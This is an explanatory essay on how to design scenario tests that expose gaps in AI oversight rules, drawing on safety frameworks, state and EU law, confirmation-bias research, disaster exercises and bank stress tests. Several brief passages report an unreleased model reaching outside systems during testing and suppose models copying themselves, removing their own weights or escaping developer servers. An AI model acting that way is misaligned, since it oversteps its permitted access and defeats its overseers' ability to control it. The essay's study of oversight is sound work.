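# Designing hypothetical scenarios that expose gaps in AI oversight rules

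## What is being tested and what counts as a gap

A scenario test checks a set of rules against a scenario, a hypothetical case detailed enough to work out what the rules require. Bank supervisors and emergency planners have long used such tests. Regulators and AI developers now use them on AI oversight rules, meaning the laws, company safety frameworks and internal procedures intended to keep dangerous AI development or use in check. Rules may pass because they are sound or because the test's designer chose cases they were certain to handle, and someone who sees only the result can't tell which. Distinguishing the two starts with setting out what the rules contain and what would count as a failure.

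### The rules at the end of 2026

Much of the detail is in safety frameworks, which developers write themselves. In these documents, a developer publishes which risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Nine gave conditions for holding back a release, but four of the twelve gave none for halting development.

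That count is a year old, and some of the documents have since changed a lot. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but most of the headings in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, are about Risk Reports and their review by outsiders. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but left open whether the rewrite would do good overall.

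OpenAI's rules are also changing. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with Californian and European law, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. By August the company was tightening its controls because an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. Anyone testing rules that change this fast has to record the version and date tested, because otherwise the developer can answer every finding by pointing to a newer version.

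Three American state laws build on these company documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, as recorded in the AI legislation database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own framework. The RAISE Act in New York uses nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

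Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further on paper. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. But under the Act, the audits and the duty to have a framework begin only in January 2028. The penalties match those in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable for them.

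The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to meet them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in other ways. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026: it can request access to a model, require providers to reduce a risk, fine them up to 3% of global turnover, and request that they withdraw a model.

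### From trigger to report

Under all of these rules, protection depends on a chain of five steps. Something sets off the rule (the trigger), someone assesses how serious the matter is (the assessment), and a person or committee decides what to do (the decision). Someone then has to carry out that decision (the action) and inform the authorities or the public (the report).

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 followed this order. An early assessment suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. That conclusion triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI announced it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

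The table shows where each step comes from. In its last row, the deadlines for the states come from Skadden, and those for signatories of the code come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Step | Company frameworks | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold or a scheduled test | A new release, or a critical safety incident | Checkpoints the developer sets in advance, a market launch, or a serious incident |
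| Assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes | A full risk assessment before launch |
| Decision | A body inside the company | The developer's own | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| Action | Stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Reduce the risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary |
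| Report | Varies by company | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

The middle of the state column is nearly empty because the legislatures wrote the trigger and the report but left the three steps between them to the company. Any gap in a company's framework is therefore also a gap in the law. The EU code goes further by barring signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But signatories also write the criteria for "acceptable". They must justify those criteria and include a safety margin, and since August the Commission has had the power to object.

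Many of the triggers also depend on release. California's transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. For models used only internally, a large developer sends the state periodic summaries of its own risk assessments. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. The model that got into outside systems last summer was unreleased. OpenAI has since argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move a trigger earlier, into training. In late September, it was still working on the framework for this.

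### Five kinds of gap

A gap is a harmful case in which the rules do not produce the protective action when the people who have to apply them follow them as written. The test uses the wording of the rules, even if everybody knows the drafters meant something else. The rules also have to work with the information those people have at the time, and they may be a duty engineer and a lawyer at three in the morning.

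A gap is different from a breach, because a good rule that a company ignores may need no repair. The EU code distinguishes the two by requiring signatories to assess periodically both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have adhered to it. The Illinois audit focuses mainly on adherence. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls, so a developer could receive a clean audit while following a framework that has gaps.

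Gaps come in five kinds:

- The rule does not cover the case. A thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody is hurt, so the theft is not a critical safety incident in California.
- The threshold misses the case. A model turns out to be very good at breaking into power stations, but its training took fewer than 10^26 operations and the duties in the state laws never begin.
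- Two rules conflict, or one rule has two readings. One procedure tells staff to shut a misbehaving model down at once and another tells them to keep it running for the investigators.
- Nobody has authority to act. Copies of a model are doing damage from a cloud company's servers, the developer cannot switch them off, and the cloud company is waiting for an instruction that no one has the power to give.
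- The action comes too late. A security team may cut a model's network access only after confirming that it is copying itself elsewhere, and confirmation takes longer than the copying.

Distinguishing the kinds of gap matters because each needs a different repair. If the rules left out a case, a new clause can cover it. A bad threshold needs a different number or a different thing to measure. Missing authority requires appointing someone or signing a contract with another company. Redrafting often can't fix lateness, because the delay comes from how fast people notice things and how soon a committee can meet.

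Some researchers think such gaps are common. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that company frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. According to the paper, the frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for several cases: a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, AI agents committing crimes at scale, psychological harm to vulnerable users, and a model that escapes its developer's servers but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha adds that no single actor has authority over everyone who would need to respond. The list is a persuasive guide to where gaps might be, but it is weaker evidence that they exist, because the paper does not check the cases against each framework clause by clause. For the escaped model, at least one relevant rule exists outside the company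 documents. The EU code counts a model's removal of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt, though reporting does not ensure that anyone would act in time.

### Forms of test

The easiest form of test is a reading, which takes an afternoon. Two people should separately take the same written case and go through the rules, noting at each step what the rules require and of whom. If both are careful and still reach different answers, they have found a rule that can be read two ways.

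In a tabletop exercise, people play their own or assigned roles and decide how to respond as a scenario unfolds. This is a better way to find missing authority than checking an organisation chart, which nearly always has a name in the right box. The problem appears only when two players each turn out to be waiting for the other to act. In a live drill, staff carry out the response by reaching the person on call, revoking the credentials and taking the servers offline. Drills cost more and disrupt real work, but they measure how long a shutdown takes, which a tabletop exercise can only estimate.

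A calculation alone can show that a response would come too late. Suppose a company needs 30 hours to notice that a model is copying itself, 20 to convene the committee that can stop it and 10 to carry out the shutdown. If the copying takes 48 hours, the 60-hour response ends 12 hours too late, even if everyone does their job well. Mengesha describes a more elaborate version called Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a candidate strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find those in which it fails.

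Mengesha also proposes a method between a reading and an exercise. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file in advance what they would do in each one. The authority could then compare the filings and look for missing or conflicting responses. This is only a proposal, but it would test several organisations' rules together, whereas a developer's own exercise tests only that developer's rules.

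None of these forms tests the model. A model evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do, whereas a scenario test starts from an assumed result and examines what would follow from it. The test can also assume that the evaluators got the result wrong. The word "scenario" can cause confusion because signatories of the EU code have to develop "systemic risk scenarios", which they use to estimate the risk from a model. A company could have many of these and still not know whether its own committee would act on one.

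Training staff is also a separate purpose from testing. A trainer wants people to leave knowing the procedure, and will help a player who gets stuck. For a tester, the point where a competent player gets stuck may be the most useful finding of the day, and a hint from the facilitator would spoil it. An organisation can run one event for both purposes, but it should decide beforehand which takes priority when they conflict.

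### Detection power

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the test's detection power, which is the chance that the rules fail the test if they contain a gap. Detection power differs from severity, which is how bad the events in a scenario are. A scenario in which a million people die has almost no detection power if the rules plainly cover it.

A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 50% chance that the rules contain a gap. Suppose too that sound rules pass 95% of the time, the remaining 5% being false alarms, as when a player misreads a clause. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that rules which have passed still contain a gap:

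P(gap | pass) = P(gap) × P(pass | gap) ÷ [P(gap) × P(pass | gap) + P(sound) × P(pass | sound)]

Assume that an organisation's rules have a 50% chance of having a gap before testing, and that a test passes 95% of rules without one. A weak test, with a detection power of 20%, passes 80% of rules that have a gap. If the organisation's rules pass it, their chance of having a gap falls only to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 46%. If they pass a test that passes only 20% of rules with a gap, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 17%.

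The starting figure of 50% is an assumption, and a sceptic can change it. If someone starts out 90% sure that there is a gap, a pass on the weak test lowers that to 88%, and a pass on the strong test lowers it to 65%.

If we again start from a 50% chance of a gap, rules that fail the weak test have an 80% chance of containing one, and rules that fail the strong test have a 94% chance. So a failure deserves more trust than a pass, even when the test is weak, provided that false alarms really are as rare as 5%.

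In principle, an organisation could make up for a weak test by repeating it. About nine passes in a row on the weak test would be equivalent to one pass on the strong one, but only if the tests are independent, each with a fresh 20% chance of catching the gap. Nine exercises by the same team, using the same kind of case, are far from independent, because whatever led the team to overlook the gap the first time will probably still be there the ninth.

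## Why exercises tend to confirm the rules they test

Two causes can keep a team from seeing a gap, however often it runs the exercise. People tend to check a rule against the kind of case it was written for, and the organisations that run exercises often have reasons to hope for a good result. The evidence for the first cause comes mostly from laboratory studies, while the evidence for the second is messier and comes from a few disasters that investigators have examined in detail.

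### Wason's number rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students could write down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason would tell them whether each set fitted the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

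The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers went up in twos. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, hear "yes" both times and become surer. But those numbers fit both rules, so a "yes" doesn't show which is right. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown the student that the idea was wrong, because those numbers fit only the actual rule.

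Of the 22 who got it wrong, 15 had not tried any set of numbers that conflicted with the reasons they had given. The 22 also stopped sooner, after fewer than four sets on average, while the six successful students tried eight. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set still fitted that rule in just over half of cases, and three students reworded the rejected rule without trying any new numbers.

The task is a harsh test of ordinary reasoning, because Wason designed it so that confirming evidence would almost certainly mislead. Some students may also have assumed that a number puzzle has only one possible answer. Of the 13 who announced just one wrong rule, 10 got the right one next, so they could search differently once someone told them to. This is hard to carry over to an exercise, because nobody in the room knows the right answer.

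An oversight rule can be too narrow in the same way as "going up in twos". Suppose a safety framework requires action when a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. If evaluators in the scenario find that ability, the framework will probably work. A dozen variations will end the same way, and none of them will show what happens when the danger comes from an ability that the threshold does not measure.

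### Start from harm

Psychologists often call the students' behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this was too harsh and described it as a preference for positive tests. A positive test of an oversight rule examines a case to which the rule applies, and a negative test examines one to which it does not. Wason's students could not discover their mistake through positive tests because every case that fit their guess also fit the true rule. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, say "consecutive even numbers", a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would have exposed the mistake, and no negative test could have.

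Suppose an oversight rule covers 1,000 possible cases, of which 100 are harmful. The rule triggers on 80 cases, and 70 of those are harmful. It makes 40 mistakes, made up of 10 false alarms and 30 missed harms. The chance of exposing one of them depends on which cases the tester draws from.

| Cases drawn from | Number of cases | Mistakes among them | Chance that a case exposes a mistake | Kind of mistake |
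|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the rule | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | False alarm |
| Outside the rule | 920 | 30 | 3.3% | Missed harm |
| The harmful cases | 100 | 30 | 30% | Missed harm |
| The harmless cases | 900 | 10 | 1.1% | False alarm |

Klayman and Ha defend positive testing, which means testing cases that trigger the rule. When the thing to be predicted is rare and the rule picks out roughly the right number of cases, positive tests expose mistakes more often than negative ones. A tester who knows only which cases trigger the rule, and wants to find as many mistakes as possible, should therefore choose from those cases.

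But every mistake found that way is a false alarm, which is not a gap because no harm goes unanswered. However many scenarios it contains, such a test cannot detect cases the rule fails to cover. A tester could run all 80 cases inside the rule and learn nothing about the 30 harms it misses.

The obvious correction is to draw cases from outside the rule, but this is slow because the 30 missed harms are mixed in with 890 harmless cases. Ten different cases from outside the rule have a 28% chance of including at least one missed harm, while ten from among the harmful cases have a 98% chance. Both groups contain the same 30 missed harms, so drawing from the smaller group is more likely to find one. When the danger is rare, the harmful cases are nearly always the smaller group.

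So the designer should search for gaps by first choosing a harm and only then checking whether the rules would trigger a response. Klayman and Ha point out that storm researchers similarly study the places where tornadoes have struck as well as the places where their theory predicts them.

To find harms that a rule misses, designers need a way of recognising harm that does not depend on the rule. Epidemiologists can start with diagnosed patients, but AI oversight has a fairly short record of incidents, so designers have to imagine many of their cases. They might use a premortem, in which people suppose that a plan has already failed and explain why. If they take their idea of harm from the framework's own list of risks, they will again be choosing cases that the rule already covers.

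The numbers also measure only whether a rule triggers. A rule can trigger on a harmful case and still fail because nobody has authority to act or the action comes too late. Positive tests can find these gaps, so a scenario set needs some positive tests.

The wording of a scenario can make it useless as a test. In personality studies that Klayman and Ha review, people asked to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, because both accept the premise. Similarly, an exercise may tell a developer's safety committee that evaluators have confirmed a dangerous capability and ask what the committee will do next. Even an excellent answer would not show whether evaluators would notice the capability and report it, because the question assumes they did.

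In 1980 Tweney and colleagues repeated Wason's task but labelled each set of numbers DAX or MED instead of "yes" or "no". According to Klayman and Ha, people then used even fewer negative tests than usual but did far better. They treated MED as a second rule and looked for cases that fitted it, which helped them find the limits of the first. Telling an exercise team to be more critical may therefore achieve less than giving it a rival claim to support, such as that the framework fails whenever a model is used only internally.

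### Reasons to avoid bad news

A habit of thought would matter less if someone in the organisation badly wanted to find gaps in the rules. The law professor Van Loo argues in *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) that American agencies, left to themselves, often design exercises that obscure their own failures. The paper counts role-played emergencies as stress tests, and finds the same weaknesses in public health, disaster response and finance.

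The exercises are voluntary, so an agency can keep postponing one, and its head can skip it. They are usually secret, so the public, and sometimes Congress, can't press the agency to fix the problems it found. Nobody grades the exercises, and their scenarios are unimaginative. Bank regulators, for example, mostly tested for a repeat of earlier shocks.

Of these, the lack of a grade protects the rules most, since an organisation can't fail an exercise that has no standard for failing. Van Loo adds that the two best-known American examples, Hurricane Pam and Crimson Contagion, fixed the number of deaths and illnesses in advance, so nothing the players decided could change it. They never learned how many lives a better decision would have saved, or how many more people a worse one would have harmed.

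An agency has reasons to avoid harsh findings. Its head gains from appearing successful, and a harsh report can leak or come out through a freedom-of-information request, with consequences for careers and budgets. Van Loo is right to say only that this "may explain" why the two agencies chose not to grade their exercises, because other explanations fit as well. An AI developer has similar reasons. An employee who finds a gap in the safety framework makes work for colleagues, may delay a release, and leaves a written record that a regulator or court could later ask to see.

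### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for New Orleans but turned away at the last moment. People who narrowly escape a disaster often conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought. Van Loo gives the example of NASA, whose scientists saw insulating foam break off during several launches and were reassured when the shuttles returned safely. In 2003 foam pierced the wing of the space shuttle Columbia, and seven people died. Louisiana's emergency planners drew the opposite conclusion from Georges. They met in autumn 1999 to work out what a direct hit would have done, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan.

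According to the chapter *Hurricane Pam* in the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, FEMA did not respond to the first request. A second request, in August 2001, led to a contract and a kickoff meeting, but the project stalled over budgets, staffing and disagreements about its scope. FEMA did not approve the money for an exercise until March 2004, nearly five years after the planners first met, and the planners had to spend it by the end of September.

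The state's planners proposed 14 topics for the exercise. FEMA officials said this would cost too much, so the planners dropped six, including evacuating New Orleans before the storm. They also decided that water would flow over the city's levees but not break through them. At a hearing published as *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Susan Collins, chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, attributed both omissions to FEMA's reduced funding.

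About 300 officials took part in the exercise from 16 to 23 July 2004. At the same hearing, Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM developed the scenario for FEMA, compared its predictions with the real storm.

| | Hurricane Pam scenario | Hurricane Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Levees | Water came over the top | Water came over the top, and some levees broke |
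| People made homeless | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| People without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Refineries shut down | 9 | 7 |
| Share of people leaving beforehand | 36% | 80–90%, on early indications |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 known in Louisiana, with 3,000 to 4,000 people missing |

Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported that the cutbacks had led to the simulation of a less severe storm. The scenario was less severe in that it dropped the levee breach, but it still put 10 to 20 feet of water in New Orleans and killed tens of thousands of people. Without the breach, participants didn't have to deal with water that kept flowing in through a hole or decide who would close it.

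Leaving out the evacuation probably did more harm. Witnesses told the Senate's investigators that state and local plans already covered it, whereas hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. Leaving it out was a reasonable way to save a small budget, but it was backwards as a test of rules because it exempted a plan from scrutiny simply because the plan existed. FEMA already knew of a serious problem that the plan had to address. Its regional office had published a study in May 2002 that put the number of people without transport in the New Orleans area at about 100,000.

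Transport did eventually come up. FEMA postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, and the workshop on moving people by bus after the storm took place only in late July 2005. The participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall. The city's emergency chief told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The participants estimated that transport planning was less than 10% done, and Katrina struck a month later.

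The people who could have settled such matters were mostly absent in 2004. Mark Wallace, one of the designers, told investigators that the FEMA director, the governor and the mayor could have reached binding agreements if they had attended. Wayne Fairley, who worked on the design for FEMA, was more comfortable with the turnout and thought those present could take the findings back to their superiors. Drivers were still lacking a year later, which favours Wallace's view, although the mayor's attendance would not have guaranteed a contract with a bus company.

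### Crimson Contagion

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held its pandemic exercise in 2019, the year before COVID-19 reached most of the world. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists four events: an internal discussion in January, a tabletop exercise for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to Van Loo, the series involved 12 federal agencies, 12 states, 96 local jurisdictions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations, mostly working through meetings and conference calls.

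The imagined disease was a strain of influenza that began in China and travelled with airline passengers. American doctors first detected it in Chicago, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days later. By then, the forecast was that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would be hospitalised and 586,000 would die. Political Wire (2020) repeated these figures from a New York Times story, which also summarised the main finding that the federal government was underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated.

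That finding came from HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), which HHS did not make public and reached the press only in March 2020. The draft predicted shortages of ventilators, needles and syringes. Van Loo found no evidence that the department ever finished the report, but HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020 and is no longer labeled a draft.

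On Van Loo's reading of the draft, the exercise never examined whether the country could quickly expand its capacity to test people for the virus. The slow expansion of testing became one of the worst American failures of early 2020. Laboratories needed federal approval to run tests, and approval was so slow that for months tens of thousands of facilities that could have helped ran none. In the first weeks, South Korea and the Netherlands each carried out more than 300 times as many tests per head as the United States. Preparing a fast approval procedure in advance would have cost little.

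The way the organisers supplied information may partly explain the omission. Early in the exercise, they told the players that the country had reported more than 12,000 cases. IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* describes how the company, which had also worked on Hurricane Pam, produced artificial case data for the players to analyse. In a real outbreak, a count like that exists only if laboratories can test people. The organisers gave the players the results of testing, the step that later failed, so nobody had to ask how they would get them.

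An exercise in which players decide on social distancing once they know the case numbers tests the decision and the action, but not the trigger or the assessment. An exercise for an AI developer can have the same gap if every inject (new information given to players during play) is accurate and arrives on time. For instance, a test modelled on OpenAI's Astra case would skip the whole assessment if it opened with the final result.

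### How much these cases prove

Both exercises became famous because a disaster followed. If an exercise finds a gap and someone repairs it, there may be no disaster, and legal scholars are unlikely to write about it. Van Loo acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias and allows that such exercises may have prevented worse outcomes. Two American emergencies can't show how often exercises hide gaps. To learn that, researchers would need a sample of exercises chosen before anyone knew what happened next.

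Neither exercise fully confirmed its rules. Hurricane Pam predicted the flooding, the overwhelmed hospitals and the failing generators, and the Crimson Contagion report warned of shortages that then occurred. In those respects the scenarios worked, but the organisations did not act, or acted too late. The omissions are better, though narrower, evidence of a fault in the choice of cases. Hurricane Pam did not test the evacuation plan or include broken levees, and Crimson Contagion did not cover laboratories.

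Pam also did some good. Rescuers used a method from the workshops, in which one team brought people to dry ground by boat or helicopter and another was to take them on to medical care. Beriwal estimated that between 60,000 and 100,000 people went through this process. The Senate's chapter calls the method only half successful, because many of those people then spent days on dry ground without food, water or the buses needed to move them on.

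Sean Fontenot, who led the planning for Louisiana, told the Senate that Pam had no formal evaluation because it was meant to develop a plan, "not test a plan". The lack of a grade is therefore not proof that officials were protecting themselves. The organisers had 53 days to prepare an exercise that would normally take six months to a year, and shortages of money and time explain the delays and cuts at least as well as fear of embarrassment does. Still, people can mistake such an exercise for a test afterwards. Collins wanted to know whether leaving out evacuation had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had it under control.

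There is little controlled evidence from the field. Van Loo calls the direct evidence limited, because disasters are rare and each one unfolds differently, and offers the article's recommendations as working hypotheses. The strongest studies the article cites are about individuals. They include a review of 26 flight-simulator experiments and a study in which student nurses did better on tests of handling a deteriorating patient after practising on a virtual one. These studies show that rehearsal can improve how well a person performs a known procedure, but not which scenarios best expose a fault in the procedure itself. The evidence on that question still comes from Wason's study of students and Klayman and Ha's analysis. Researchers could test it directly by planting known gaps in a set of rules and giving the rules to several teams, with some writing scenarios from the text of the rules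 and others starting from a possible harm.

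## How bank stress tests missed the shocks that came

Bank supervisors have left a better record to study than emergency planners have, because they grade their stress tests in numbers and publish many of the scenarios. Anyone can compare an old scenario with what happened next. These comparisons mostly reflect poorly on the tests, but one early test worked very well, and the reasons for its success help explain the later failures.

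### The test of 2009

A supervisory stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital left after a few bad years. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Supervisors first write a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. A loss model, a set of equations and estimates, converts the scenario into losses on each type of loan. Supervisors then work out how much capital the bank would have left. If the result is below a target, the consequence is usually that the bank must raise money or pay less to its shareholders.

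Suppose a bank has $30 billion of capital and $500 billion of assets, weighted by risk. In the scenario it loses $40 billion and earns $25 billion. Its capital falls to $15 billion, or 3% of its weighted assets. If the target is 4%, the bank needs another $5 billion.

In February 2009, in the middle of a banking crisis, American supervisors began stress testing the country's 19 largest banking companies. They used two scenarios, one based on the consensus of forecasters and the other with a deeper, longer recession. The Federal Reserve (2009) explained in its design paper that any extra capital would be a buffer that banks could draw down as losses arrived.

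The Federal Reserve published the results in May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the worse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. All 19 had met the legal minimum for capital at the end of 2008, but ten fell short of the test's targets by a combined $185 billion. Asset sales, restructuring and better earnings than the scenario assumed had already covered $110 billion of that, which left $75 billion to raise.

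Investors believed the results. Barr (2025), who worked at the Treasury at the time and later became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that many had doubted the test would be severe enough. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and nine of the ten banks raised private money within six months. The scenario included a further steep fall in house prices, which investors feared most. Supervisors also checked the banks' own estimates and published a result for each bank.

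Public money mattered at least as much. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed the test and could not raise money elsewhere. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls this backing critical to the test's rigour, because regulators hesitate to publicly identify a weak bank unless they can limit the damage.

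The timing also helped, because by 2009 people knew where the trouble was and no longer dismissed bleak scenarios as fanciful. In *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) argue that these tests are much more useful for managing a crisis than for warning of one. They knew of no test of a whole banking system that had spotted the build-up of risk before the crisis. On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

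### Assumptions and events

The table compares five stress tests with what happened afterwards. The figures for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac come from *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen), and the 2022 figures come from *The Fed's 'stress tests' were supposed to save banks* (Tully, 2023).

| Test | What supervisors assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002–08 | House prices rise for ten quarters, then fall 11% from their peak | House prices fell almost 18% from their peak |
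| Europe, July 2010 | A recession, but no government defaults | Ireland sought a rescue four months later, largely because of its banks |
| Europe, July 2011 | A recession, but no government defaults | Dexia needed a rescue within three months, and Greece's private creditors took heavy losses in 2012 |
| United States, February 2020 | Unemployment rises by 6.5 percentage points to 10% | Unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020 |
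| United States, February 2022 | The three-month Treasury rate is 0.1% in early 2023 | The rate was 4.4% in March 2023 |

In every row, events were worse than the scenario or of a different kind. A miss alone does not make a test bad. As Frame and colleagues point out, the costs of a scenario so extreme that no company could fail after passing it might exceed the benefits. It is more useful to ask which design choice caused each miss.

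### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002 a federal regulator ran a stress test on them every quarter, and prominent economists concluded that a company that could pass the test had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

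Frame and colleagues put more of the blame on the loss model than on the scenario's mild fall in house prices. The regulator had estimated the model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated it. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, defaults ran at four to five times the level the model predicted.

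The economists then reran the test and found that if the regulator had updated its model every quarter and added information such as credit scores, the capital shortage would have appeared a year earlier than it did. If the regulator had also used the actual fall in house prices, the shortage would have appeared at the end of 2006, almost two years before the government stepped in. The timing of the fall mattered as well as its size, because default risk peaks in the first few years of a loan, when the regulator had assumed that prices would be rising.

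Even the improved version was also limited because the regulator counted only the mortgages that the companies already had, although more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because estimating their number and quality would be speculative. That was a fair point, but leaving those loans out was also a guess, and a worse one than an estimate would have been.

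The regulator left the formula unchanged for so long partly because the law required that anyone with the data be able to reproduce the test. It therefore published every equation and had to go through a cumbersome formal process to make any change. It also depended on Congress for its budget, while the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues infer that the regulator's staff were reluctant to make changes that might hurt the companies. The case is now part of the dispute over how much supervisors should publish in advance.

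### Ireland and Dexia

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November Ireland asked for an international rescue, and in March 2011 its central bank found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion. The European test had relied heavily on loss estimates from the banks and their national supervisors. For the new test, the Irish central bank hired an outside firm to estimate loan losses. The main change was therefore who estimated the losses, and a harsher scenario would not have fixed estimates that were too low.

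The second European test, in July 2011, failed eight banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed easily, with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% against a pass mark of 5%. In October it ran short of cash and needed a state rescue because it depended on short-term borrowing that lenders would no longer provide. The test measured capital, so no recession scenario, however deep, would have exposed this weakness unless supervisors had also asked how the bank would pay its bills if its lenders stopped lending.

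In both tests, supervisors applied falls in market prices only to government bonds that banks held for trading. Banks intended to hold most of their government bonds to maturity, so the results left out most of the possible loss from a default. Politics probably influenced this choice, because European governments were trying to persuade investors that no member of the euro would default, and an official scenario with a Greek default would have undermined that effort. In 2012, Greece's private creditors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

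### Unemployment in 2020, interest rates in 2022

The Federal Reserve used the same procedure to design its 2020 and 2022 scenarios. Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, explain that it models its scenarios on recessions since the Second World War and sets the path of unemployment first. It then chooses the other variables, such as interest rates and house prices, to fit that path.

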